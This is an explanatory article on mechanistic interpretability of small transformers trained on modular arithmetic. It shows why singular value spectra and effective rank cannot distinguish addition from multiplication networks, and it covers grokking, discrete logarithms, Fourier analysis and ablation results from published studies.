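# How to tell learned arithmetic representations in transformers apart when their singular value spectra look alike

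## Background: arithmetic tasks, embeddings and singular values

A neural network that works with numbers represents each number by a vector, a list of decimals, often 128 of them. Stacked together, the vectors for all the numbers form a matrix, whose singular values measure how far the vectors spread along each of their main directions. Listed from largest to smallest, these values make up the singular value spectrum, which is quick to compute and requires no prior guess about how the network works. But two networks can have nearly the same spectrum and still arrange the numbers quite differently, for instance because one learned to add and the other to multiply. Other kinds of evidence can tell such networks apart, and much of it comes from very small networks trained on very simple arithmetic.

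### Modular arithmetic as a test case

Modular arithmetic works like a clock. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The result of adding or multiplying modulo 113 is the remainder when the ordinary sum or product is divided by 113. Both 100 + 20 and 10 × 12 equal 120, so both give 7. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, few enough to list in full.

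Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained neural networks on tables like this. They wrote each entry as an equation, a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stands for the operation, and gave every number its own arbitrary symbol. The network never receives the digits of 12 or 13, and nothing in their symbols marks the two numbers as neighbours. It is trained on part of the table and must fill in the rest. If the vectors end up in a recognisable order, the network learned that order from the equations.

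The same paper reported the effect that made these tasks popular. A network would first memorise its training equations while doing no better than chance on the others, then start to get the others right long afterwards. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking. In their example with the longest delay, division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen equations took nearly a million steps to catch up.

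A network past that point cannot be relying only on memorised pairs, because it correctly answers pairs that were not in its training data. Its weights capture the operation in some way, and the network is small enough that researchers can hope to find out how. Pearce and colleagues compare such models to the fruit flies used in neuroscience, whose brains are small enough to map connection by connection. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) calls modular addition a "standard testbed" for this kind of research.

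Grokking does not always happen. Pearce and colleagues found that it disappears if the model size, amount of data or other training settings are wrong. In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks never generalised on some operations within the training budget. For example, they failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the table.

### From "a, b, =" to an answer

These studies usually use a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one or two layers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, copied their design and settings for multiplication modulo 113. The input is a sequence of three symbols, or tokens: a, b and an equals sign.

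Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, in which the entry for that number is 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix selects one row, so the matrix works as a lookup table with one row per token and 128 trainable values in each row. The network then adds a learned vector for the token's position in the sequence.

The attention layer combines information from the vectors for a and b, which have been separate up to this point. It has four heads. Each head computes how much weight the equals sign should give to each position, then adds a weighted mixture of the vectors at those positions to the vector at the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 units then processes the resulting vector. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the vector's 128 entries and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A second set of weights turns the 512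 results back into 128 entries. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts those entries into one score, or logit, for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

All these matrices start out random. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800 sums, using all of them at each of 40,000 steps. They also applied weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero. Their networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on the unseen sums after around 10,000 steps. Nguyen's network trained on 3,763 products, had memorised them by about step 500, and generalised between steps 9,000 and 14,000.

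The word "representation" can refer to the vectors at any of these stages. A single number's representation is its row in the embedding matrix, and an intermediate result's representation is the vector at the equals sign, after attention or after the MLP.

### The discrete logarithm

Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for the nonzero numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 5, for example, the first three powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. The next is 2³ = 8, which equals 3 modulo 5, and then 2⁴ = 16, which equals 1, so the cycle starts again. Because the powers of 2 include all four nonzero numbers, 2 is called a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so 1, 2, 4 and 3 have the discrete logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3.

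To multiply 4 by 3, add their logarithms, 2 + 3 = 5. The cycle has length 4, so 5 counts as 1, and the number with logarithm 1 is 2. Direct calculation agrees, since 12 leaves 2 after division by 5. Multiplication modulo 5 has become addition modulo 4. The change is visible in the multiplication table if the numbers stand in the order of their logarithms:

| × | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
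| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the left, as in an addition table. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, the rows are 1 2 3 4, then 2 4 1 3, then 3 1 4 2, then 4 3 2 1, and no row is a shifted copy of the one above it.

For the prime 113, Nguyen uses the generator 3. The powers of 3 modulo 113 begin 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and return to 1 after 112 steps, so the logarithms run from 0 to 111. Zero has no logarithm because no power of 3 is divisible by 113, so Nguyen leaves it out of the multiplication task. The multiplication network therefore uses 112 numbers, while the addition network uses all 113.

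Power and colleagues pointed out that, for a network that receives only arbitrary symbols, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so neither can be harder to learn than the other. The renaming still matters when inspecting the trained network, because vectors that follow a regular pattern when ordered by the numbers' discrete logarithms can look like noise in the order 1, 2, 3.

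Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, took the embedding matrix from a network that had grokked one operation modulo 97, froze it in a new network, and trained the rest of that network on another operation. Embeddings from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa. The researchers found no such benefit between multiplication and either addition or subtraction.

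### The singular value decomposition

Let E be an embedding matrix with n rows, one per number, and d columns. In Nguyen's network n is 112 and d is 128. The singular value decomposition writes E as a product of three matrices,

E = U S Vᵀ,

where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. Every matrix has such a decomposition.

The columns of V are directions in the vectors' d-dimensional space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The first is the direction along which the vectors' squared coordinates, measured from the origin, have the largest sum over all the numbers. Each later column has the largest sum among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. S has the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the square of each singular value equals the sum for its direction. U has one row per number, and each of its columns gives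 every number's coordinate along one direction, scaled so that the column has length 1. The vector of a number a is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its singular value and by a's entry in the matching column of U.

For example, an embedding can place the four nonzero numbers modulo 5 at quarter turns of a circle with radius 1, in the order of their logarithms, with 1 at (1, 0), 2 at (0, 1), 4 at (−1, 0) and 3 at (0, −1). The squared coordinates along each axis sum to 2, so both singular values are √2, about 1.41. The columns of V are the two axes. The first column of U, read in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, is 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0, which is one full wave of a cosine sampled at four points, and the second column is the matching sine. Rearranging the numbers among the same four points changes the columns of U but leaves both singular values at √2.

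Nguyen's matrix has one row per number. Nanda and colleagues use one column per number, which swaps the roles of U and V, so the patterns across numbers are in V. The singular values are the same in both layouts.

### Geometry, information and algorithm

We can ask whether two networks arrange the numbers in the same shape, whether one can read the same facts about a number from its vector in both, and whether both compute the answer from the inputs by the same steps. Discussions of learned representations often conflate these three questions, but two networks can be alike in one of these ways and differ in another, so each question needs different evidence.

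The Gram matrix G = E Eᵀ, the table of inner products between all pairs of number vectors, describes their shape, or geometry, exactly. It determines every distance, since the squared distance between the vectors of a and b is G(a,a) + G(b,b) − 2G(a,b), and it stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together. With the decomposition above, G = U S² Uᵀ, which doesn't involve V. The geometry therefore depends on both the singular values and the patterns in U, while a comparison of spectra uses only the singular values.

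The information in an embedding is what can be recovered from its vectors, which depends on the method used. If all 112 rows differ, a large enough lookup table can recover any property of a number from its row, so asking what information an embedding contains is only meaningful if the method is restricted. The usual restriction is to a linear readout, which can only take weighted sums of a row's entries. Two embeddings with the same Gram matrix differ by at most a rotation or reflection, so a linear readout can recover the same information from both. However, two embeddings can have the same linearly recoverable information and different Gram matrices. For example, stretching one direction tenfold changes the distances between rows, but a linear readout can compensate by dividing the weight on that direction by ten.

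Representations that resemble each other in weaker ways may not even contain the same information. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, including a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that passes a running memory from token to token. In both, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 had strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and the component with period 10 was larger in the LSTM. Yet a linear reader scored 85 at recovering the last digit from the transformer's vectors, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and only at chance level from the LSTM's.

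The algorithm is harder to identify. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of studying an information-processing system. Any two networks that fill in the whole table correctly agree at the computational level, since they produce the same outputs. They may still differ in the steps they use to compute those outputs and in the geometry of their representations.

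*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows the second point using networks with a single hidden layer. The task is XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero changes no output, but the unit's activity enters every inner product in the hidden layer's Gram matrix. By adding, copying and rescaling such units, Theiss and colleagues obtained networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. They also found networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated Gram matrices. Their proofs do not cover transformers, but there too, an embedding dimension that later weights multiply by zero still counts towards every distance between embeddings.

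Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a system that can carry out an algorithm while the information it processes stays unreadable. This technique allows calculations on data that remain encrypted. Each step yields an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. The steps could be those of plain addition, and an analyst without the key could not read any of them. The technique is generally too slow for many practical uses, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a hint that practical constraints push trained networks towards more readable formats. By their fairly strict standard, a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if the expected content can be reliably decoded from it and changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

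Researchers disagree about whether networks that learn modular addition with the same embedding geometry can use different algorithms. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, that both start from an embedding with the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza adds the two vectors and so lands inside the circle. If that is right, the embedding matrix alone can't show which algorithm a network uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept the circles in the embedding but reject the distinction between the algorithms. They downloaded the original trained models and found nearly identical arrangements in the first layer after attention, where the two algorithms should differ.

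## What singular values show and what they leave out

Singular values are useful for tracking a single network through training, but they are a poor way to distinguish addition from multiplication. A short proof shows that, under fairly ordinary conditions, they can't distinguish the two at all.

### Effective rank, stable rank and spectral gaps

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. In a trained matrix hardly any value is exactly zero, so researchers use softer counts. The most common is effective rank, which Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compute by dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them. The results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, and

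effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the normalised values, which is largest when they are all equal. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) squares the singular values before normalising them, which gives the large ones more weight. Both versions are called "effective rank", so values from different papers may not be comparable.

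Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A spectral gap is the difference between two neighbouring singular values. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses the first two gaps, s₁ − s₂ and s₂ − s₃.

Suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and an effective rank of 1.75. If the values are squared first, as in Truong, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.38. The stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11, and the gap between the two values is 2. All these figures describe how unevenly the total spread is divided between the two directions.

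Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to activations instead of weights in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They collect the vectors that a network produces just before its output layer for many inputs, subtract the average vector from each, and arrange the results in a matrix. Dividing each squared singular value of this matrix by the sum of all of them gives the shares pᵢ. The entropy of these shares, divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions, ranges from 0, when all the variation is along one direction, to 1, when every direction has an equal share.

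### Following one network through training

These summaries do track generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with the same settings and different random seeds, and 29 of them grokked. All 29 memorised their training sums within 250 steps but took from 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen sums. The effective rank of the weights leading into the MLP fell most steeply about 900 steps, on average, after a network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in seven networks that only memorised, six of which had weaker weight decay.

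The comparison starts at step 4,000 because weight decay shrinks the random starting weights early in training. This alone lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network ever generalises.

Another experiment by Mehendale and Chopra shows how much effective rank can change while performance stays the same. They took networks without attention that already answered every unseen sum correctly and trained them further with different values of ε, a tiny constant in the optimiser's update formula. Test accuracy stayed at 100%, but the effective rank of the first layer went from about 115 to 117.8 with the largest ε and to 94.7 with the smallest.

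It also matters when the spectra are measured, because embeddings with similar effective ranks at grokking can differ widely later in training. Truong trained small networks on addition modulo 59 while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. At two neighbouring weight sizes, the embeddings had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking, when test accuracy first reached 90%. After much longer training, these had fallen to about 42 and 12.

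Two papers seem to disagree on whether compression comes before or after generalisation. Truong and colleagues found that the entropy of the activations dropped below 0.609 in all ten of their runs, on average 1,020 steps before accuracy on unseen equations reached 99%. With only ten runs, their confidence interval includes a true rate as low as 69%. Mehendale and Chopra found the steepest fall 900 steps after generalisation, but the fall began about 1,900 steps before their 95% mark, so part of the difference comes from the choice of markers. The papers also measure different things, since Truong and colleagues analysed activations and Mehendale and Chopra analysed weights.

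Architecture also changes the order. Truong added layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, to a transformer and changed nothing else. The share of the embedding's compression completed by the time the network grokked fell from 87% to 25%.

None of this shows that low effective rank causes generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the MLP's input weights from the start, leaving more directions than the finished solution needs, and grokking came no sooner on average. Truong and colleagues delayed grokking by mixing activations to keep their entropy high, but they also saw entropy collapse in networks without attention that never grokked. Some compression may be necessary but not sufficient for these transformers to generalise.

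Spectral gaps depend just as much on the setting. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* found that the gap between the second and third singular values of an attention matrix shrank before grokking across four arithmetic operations. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studied networks trained on bracket matching and on translating commands into actions. In these networks, the gap between the first and second singular values was still small at grokking and kept growing long afterwards, which the paper treats as a consequence of grokking.

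Spectra can also be useful in much larger models. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, trained language models of 12 to 48 layers with different batch sizes, the amount of text processed per update. Early in training, they measured how quickly the smaller eigenvalues of the activation covariance fall off. Within each family of 12-layer models, this rate ranked the batch sizes almost perfectly by how much text they would need to reach a target loss (mean rank correlation 0.97). Runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes still had clearly different spectra.

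### Why rearranging the numbers changes nothing

To see what the spectrum leaves out, take the decomposition E = U S Vᵀ and reorder the rows of E, so that the same vectors now belong to different numbers. Reordering rows amounts to multiplying by a permutation matrix P, a matrix of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column:

PE = (PU) S Vᵀ.

Multiplying U by P reorders the entries of every column in the same way, so the columns of PU still have length 1 and are still at right angles to one another. This gives a valid singular value decomposition of the new matrix with the same S. By the same argument, rotating all the vectors together changes only V. Two matrices of the same size have the same singular values exactly when multiplying one by a rotation or reflection on the left and another on the right can produce the other. A permutation is a special case of the multiplication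 on the left.

Effective rank, stable rank and the gaps between singular values depend only on the singular values, so they are the same for any two matrices with the same spectrum. The same is true of any other summary computed from the singular values alone.

The smallest useful example has four numbers. Addition modulo 4 puts 0, 1, 2 and 3 at successive quarter turns of a circle. Multiplication modulo 5, as described earlier, puts 1, 2, 4 and 3 at the same four points, in the order of their discrete logarithms. With the rows in ordinary numerical order, the two embeddings are:

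| Row | Addition modulo 4 | Multiplication modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 at (1, 0) | 1 at (1, 0) |
| 2nd | 1 at (0, 1) | 2 at (0, 1) |
| 3rd | 2 at (−1, 0) | 3 at (0, −1) |
| 4th | 3 at (0, −1) | 4 at (−1, 0) |

Both embeddings use the same four points, so both have the singular values √2 and √2 calculated earlier for multiplication modulo 5. The effective rank is 2 and the gap is 0.

The Gram matrices differ, but the two spectra alone are not enough to show this. The second and third rows are a quarter turn apart in the addition embedding, at a distance of √2, and on opposite sides of the circle in the multiplication embedding, at a distance of 2.

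Networks with different spectra can also compute the same function. Doubling the first coordinate of every vector in the addition embedding, and halving every later weight that multiplies it, leaves all outputs unchanged. But the singular values become 2√2 and √2, the effective rank drops from 2 to 1.89, and the stable rank from 2 to 1.25. (In a real transformer without layer normalisation, everything else that writes to the coordinate must also be doubled.) *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) raises this as a general objection to judging networks by their weights alone, and reports evidence that such measures may be unrelated to how well a network generalises. Weight decay penalises some of these equivalent versions more than others, so training won't pick among them at random. This makes spectra easier to compare when the networks have had identical training, but helps much less when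 they haven't.

### Three circles for 112 numbers

Four points on one circle are too few to test most methods on, so a larger constructed example helps. It has 112 numbers, each with a six-entry vector, and comes in an addition version and a multiplication version.

Start with positions k = 0, 1, …, 111. A circle with frequency f is one that the positions wind around f times in the course of 112 steps, so position k sits at the angle 2πfk/112. The example uses the frequencies 2, 8 and 47, and the vector for position k lists the coordinates on the three circles:

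(cos 2πk·2/112, sin 2πk·2/112, cos 2πk·8/112, sin 2πk·8/112, cos 2πk·47/112, sin 2πk·47/112).

On the circle with frequency 2, each step turns about 6 degrees, and two positions land on each point. On the circle with frequency 8, eight positions land on each point. On the circle with frequency 47, each step turns about 151 degrees, so neighbouring positions are nearly opposite each other, and each of the 112 positions has its own point.

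The numbers run from 1 to 112. In the addition version, the number a has position a modulo 112, so 112 has position 0. In the multiplication version, a has position log a, its discrete logarithm modulo 113 with generator 3. The two versions therefore have the same 112 vectors but assign them to numbers differently.

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of EᵀE. Each cosine column's diagonal entry in EᵀE is the sum of cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 over all 112 positions. The cos 2θ terms go through a whole number of cycles and sum to zero, which leaves 112/2 = 56. Each sine column also gives 56. The product of two different columns is a sum of waves that also go through whole numbers of cycles, so the off-diagonal entries are zero. Therefore EᵀE = 56·I, where I is the identity matrix, and all six singular values equal √56, about 7.48. The effective rank and the stable rank are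 both 6, and the gaps between the singular values are zero. Reordering the rows doesn't change EᵀE, so these figures are the same for both versions.

The distances between particular numbers differ between the two versions. In the addition version, 1 and 3 are two positions apart, at a distance of 1.32. In the multiplication version, they are one position apart, at a distance of 1.99, because their discrete logarithms are 0 and 1. The distance in that version is also 1.99 between any other number and three times that number modulo 113, such as 3 and 9 or 9 and 27.

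If the numbers lie on circles in this embedding, the spectrum can indicate how many circles there are. Each circle needs two directions, so six equal singular values suggest three circles. Trained networks roughly follow this rule. Mehendale and Chopra found about four strong frequencies in their transformers' embeddings, which predicts eight directions, and about eight were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy. But the spectrum does not show which frequencies are present, because any three different whole-number frequencies from 1 to 55 would give the same six values as 2, 8 and 47.

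The columns of U, which the spectrum leaves out, may not directly show the missing frequencies here. When singular values are exactly equal, their directions are not unique, and a program may return any six perpendicular directions that span the same space. Each column of U can then mix all three frequencies. In a trained network, different frequencies usually have different strengths, which separates them, but a small amount of noise can mix two frequencies whose strengths are nearly the same.

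### Addition and multiplication as one training problem

The constructed example shows that two different arrangements can have the same spectrum, but not that trained networks would end up with such arrangements. For that there is a stronger argument, which builds on the renaming that Power and colleagues pointed out. It is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it compares addition modulo 112 with multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 113. It needs these assumptions:

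- Numbers enter as one-hot vectors, so the only weights tied to a particular number are its row in the embedding matrix and its column in the unembedding matrix.
- Before training, all numbers' rows are independent random draws from one distribution, and so are their columns.
- The training pairs are a random sample from the full table, of the same size for both tasks.
- The architecture and the training settings are the same, and the optimiser applies the same rule to every row and every column.

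We can turn any training run on multiplication into a run on addition by relabeling each number a as log a. In the addition run, log a starts with the embedding row and unembedding column that a had in the multiplication run, and all other starting weights are the same. Each training pair (a, b) becomes (log a, log b).

The correct answers also match, since a × b = c modulo 113 exactly when log a + log b = log c modulo 112. In the first training step, both networks therefore process the same vectors with the same weights and have the same loss. Their updates are also the same, except that they apply to rows and columns with different labels. The networks remain identical up to the labels after this step and, by the same argument, after every later step. At the end of training, the addition network's embedding matrix is the multiplication network's with its rows in another order, so the two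 matrices have the same singular values.

Because the starting rows and training pairs are random in the way described, each addition run is exactly as likely as the multiplication run it came from. Every run of either task has such a partner in the other, so the spectra of the two tasks have the same distribution across random seeds.

This rules out every method that uses only the spectra, including effective rank. Even a powerful classifier trained on the spectra of a thousand networks per task could do no better than guessing on new networks. Adding the attention and MLP weights would not help, because they are identical in the two partner runs. To tell the tasks apart, a method has to use the labels, that is, which row belongs to which number.

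Even with the same seed, an addition run and a multiplication run will normally have different spectra, for the same reason that two addition runs with different seeds do. The derivation fails if the network receives the digits of each number, or if its embeddings come from a language model already trained on text about numbers.

It also does not strictly cover the more common comparison, between addition and multiplication modulo the same prime, because the tables have different sizes. The measurements are still close. Truong trained networks on both operations modulo 59 with ordinary weight decay. The median effective rank of the embedding, computed from squared singular values, was 37 for addition and 35 for multiplication at grokking, and 18 for both after long training.

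### Measured spectra for four operations

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, provides a wider comparison, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97, each trained from three random seeds. For a one-layer transformer, Xu measured the gap between the second and third values in the spectrum of the attention weights. For a two-layer transformer, the measurement used the recent changes to the attention weights instead, with ten successive updates stacked into a matrix, and took the gap between its second and third squared singular values. The ranges over the three seeds were:

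| Operation | Weights, early | Weights, at grokking | Updates, early | Updates, at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.25–1.34 | 0.18–0.23 | 14.43–14.74 | 0.13–0.93 |
| Multiplication | 1.24–1.33 | 0.17–0.21 | 14.64–14.81 | 0.17–0.54 |
| Subtraction | 1.14–1.17 | 0.14–0.15 | 14.34–14.55 | 0.26–0.67 |
| x² + y² | 1.26–1.33 | 0.17–0.30 | 18.63–19.47 | 0.36–1.25 |

The results for addition and multiplication overlap in every column of the table, as expected from the derivation. Three seeds each are too few to rule out a small difference.

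The other two operations are somewhat easier to distinguish by their spectra. Subtraction has the smallest gaps in the weights, both early and at grokking, with no overlap with the other operations. The updates for x² + y² have clearly larger gaps early in training. These differences don't conflict with the derivation, which doesn't cover either operation. Subtraction, for example, is not addition with renamed numbers, because swapping the inputs generally changes a − b but never changes a + b. Spectra can therefore carry some information about the task, but none about a difference that consists only of renaming.

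*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) examined the effect of the leading directions of change in networks that learn arithmetic. Waves in the ordinary sum explained this effect for addition, but multiplication required waves in the discrete logarithms. The difference appeared only when the analysis used the numbers' labels.

### Keeping the values and randomising the vectors

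To check whether a property of a matrix depends on its singular values or its singular vectors, we can keep the singular values S, replace the vectors U and V with random directions, and measure the property again. If the result is about the same, the singular values account for the property, but if it changes a lot, the property depends on the vectors.

Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) ran this control on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. To score how strongly the token at position i should attend to the token at position j, a head computes xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' vectors and M is a learned matrix. Any such M is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives the same score in both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the two tokens swap places. Li measured the size of the antisymmetric part relative to all of M.

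With random singular vectors and the original singular values, this ratio is about 0.71. On this ratio or a related measure of direction, 141 of GPT-2's 144 trained attention heads deviated from their randomised versions by more than two standard deviations. The deviations also vary with a head's function. Heads that attend to the previous token tend to have a larger antisymmetric part, and heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token tend to have a smaller one. The same control can easily be applied to the three-frequency embedding of 112 numbers, although it is very different from an attention head. Randomising the embedding's singular vectors would keep all six singular values at 7.48 but destroy the circles.

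*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested whether the entries of singular vectors in trained networks look like random noise. They mostly did for small and intermediate singular values but not for the largest, which the paper takes as a sign that training had stored information in those vectors. The size of a singular value can therefore suggest which vectors to examine, but it doesn't replace examining them.

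### Changes that leave each kind of result the same

Every other method also misses some differences. Distances between number vectors can distinguish the two versions of the three-frequency example, but not an embedding from a rotated copy of it. A linear probe with no penalty on large weights can't distinguish an embedding from a rotated or stretched copy. Replacing one number's whole vector with another's and observing the output tests only what the later layers use.

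The table shows whether each result changes. The entries for rotation and stretching are for the case where the later weights adjust to keep the network's outputs the same.

| Change to the embedding | Singular values | Distances between labelled numbers | Unpenalised linear probe | Replacing whole vectors and reading the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same vectors to the numbers in another order | Same | Different | Different | Different |
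| Rotate all vectors together | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretch one direction tenfold | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Add a direction that no later weight reads | Different | Different | Different if the direction holds new information | Same |

The first row has two exceptions. Moving every number one step along the circles reorders the numbers, but it is also a rotation, so it does not change the distances. If the vectors of all 112 numbers are linearly independent, as they can be in 128 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any property of the numbers perfectly in any order. A difference could then appear only on numbers left out of the probe's training.

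## Fourier analysis suited to the operation

Fourier analysis recovers much of the information missing from the singular values by measuring waves along the numbers in a specified order. It can distinguish a network that places the numbers on circles for addition from one that places them on circles for multiplication, but the analyst has to choose the right order first. Researchers call an order and the waves along it a basis.

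### From columns to frequencies

Each column of an embedding matrix has one value per number, so plotting it against the numbers gives a curve. The discrete Fourier transform writes any such curve exactly as a constant plus waves that repeat a whole number of times over the range. For 112 numbers, the frequencies run from 1 to 56. Each needs both a cosine and a sine, because a wave can start anywhere in its cycle. (Frequency 56 is an exception and has only one wave, which alternates between +1 and −1.)

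In a matrix with 128 columns, each frequency k has 128 cosine coefficients, which form the vector cₖ, and 128 sine coefficients, which form the vector sₖ. The frequency's energy is |cₖ|² + |sₖ|², and its strength is the square root of the energy. The list of strengths is the Fourier spectrum.

If E = U S Vᵀ, the transform acts on the columns of U, each weighted by its singular value. V doesn't affect the Fourier spectrum because a rotation doesn't change the lengths of cₖ and sₖ. Tied singular values can mix frequencies in the columns of U, but this doesn't affect the spectrum either, because it sums each frequency's energy over all columns.

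The three-frequency example shows the effect of the order. Both versions have the same six singular values and a total energy of 336:

| Version | Order of the numbers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1, 2, 3, … | 112 at each of the frequencies 2, 8 and 47 |
| Multiplication | 1, 2, 3, … | 6 at each of the 56 frequencies |
| Multiplication | by discrete logarithm | 112 at each of the frequencies 2, 8 and 47 |

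The second row uses waves over 113 points, with a vector of zeros for the number 0. Its energies are exactly equal, which follows from a classical result about Gauss sums. If the numbers modulo a prime are spaced evenly around a circle by their discrete logarithms, every ordinary frequency has the same energy, so the spectrum of this regular arrangement is as flat as that of noise.

### Adding with waves

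Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds modulo 113. Write wₖ for 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for a few key frequencies k, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the angle-addition identities:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

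These need products. An MLP unit takes a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero, which creates product terms, much as squaring x + y creates 2xy. Attention can also create them, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the inputs.

To score a candidate answer c, the last matrices compute

cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc) = cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

and add the results for all key frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For other candidates the waves are out of step and partly cancel.

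Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong scores. With the three circles of the constructed example and addition modulo 112, the right answer scores 3, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 55 or 57, score 2.77. A single circle with frequency 47 would also give the right answer the highest score, but it would score 1 and the next-best answers 0.998.

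In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance. The combined map from MLP units to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along these directions, the waves in a + b explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activity.

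All this describes patterns in the weights and activations. The researchers then tested the account by ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of a network and measuring its loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
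| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without its ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

Nanda and colleagues repeated such measurements during training and found that the waves formed well before the network generalised. From about step 1,400 to step 9,400, test loss barely changed, but performance on the training sums depended increasingly on the key frequencies. Performance on unseen sums improved suddenly after that, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

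On the dispute over the Clock and Pizza circuits, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) recounts earlier findings that both can coexist in one network.

### Multiplication in two orders

Furuta and colleagues applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks trained modulo 97. It again showed a few strong frequencies for addition, but for multiplication it showed all frequencies at roughly equal strength, with larger cosine than sine components. They concluded that multiplication needs its own representations.

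Another of their experiments suggested that addition and multiplication share an algorithm. They trained a network on one operation, froze the layers between the embedding and the unembedding, and trained only a new embedding and unembedding on the other operation. With small training sets, networks learned faster this way in both directions. We would expect this if the operations differ mainly in the names of the numbers, since the names only matter at the input and the output.

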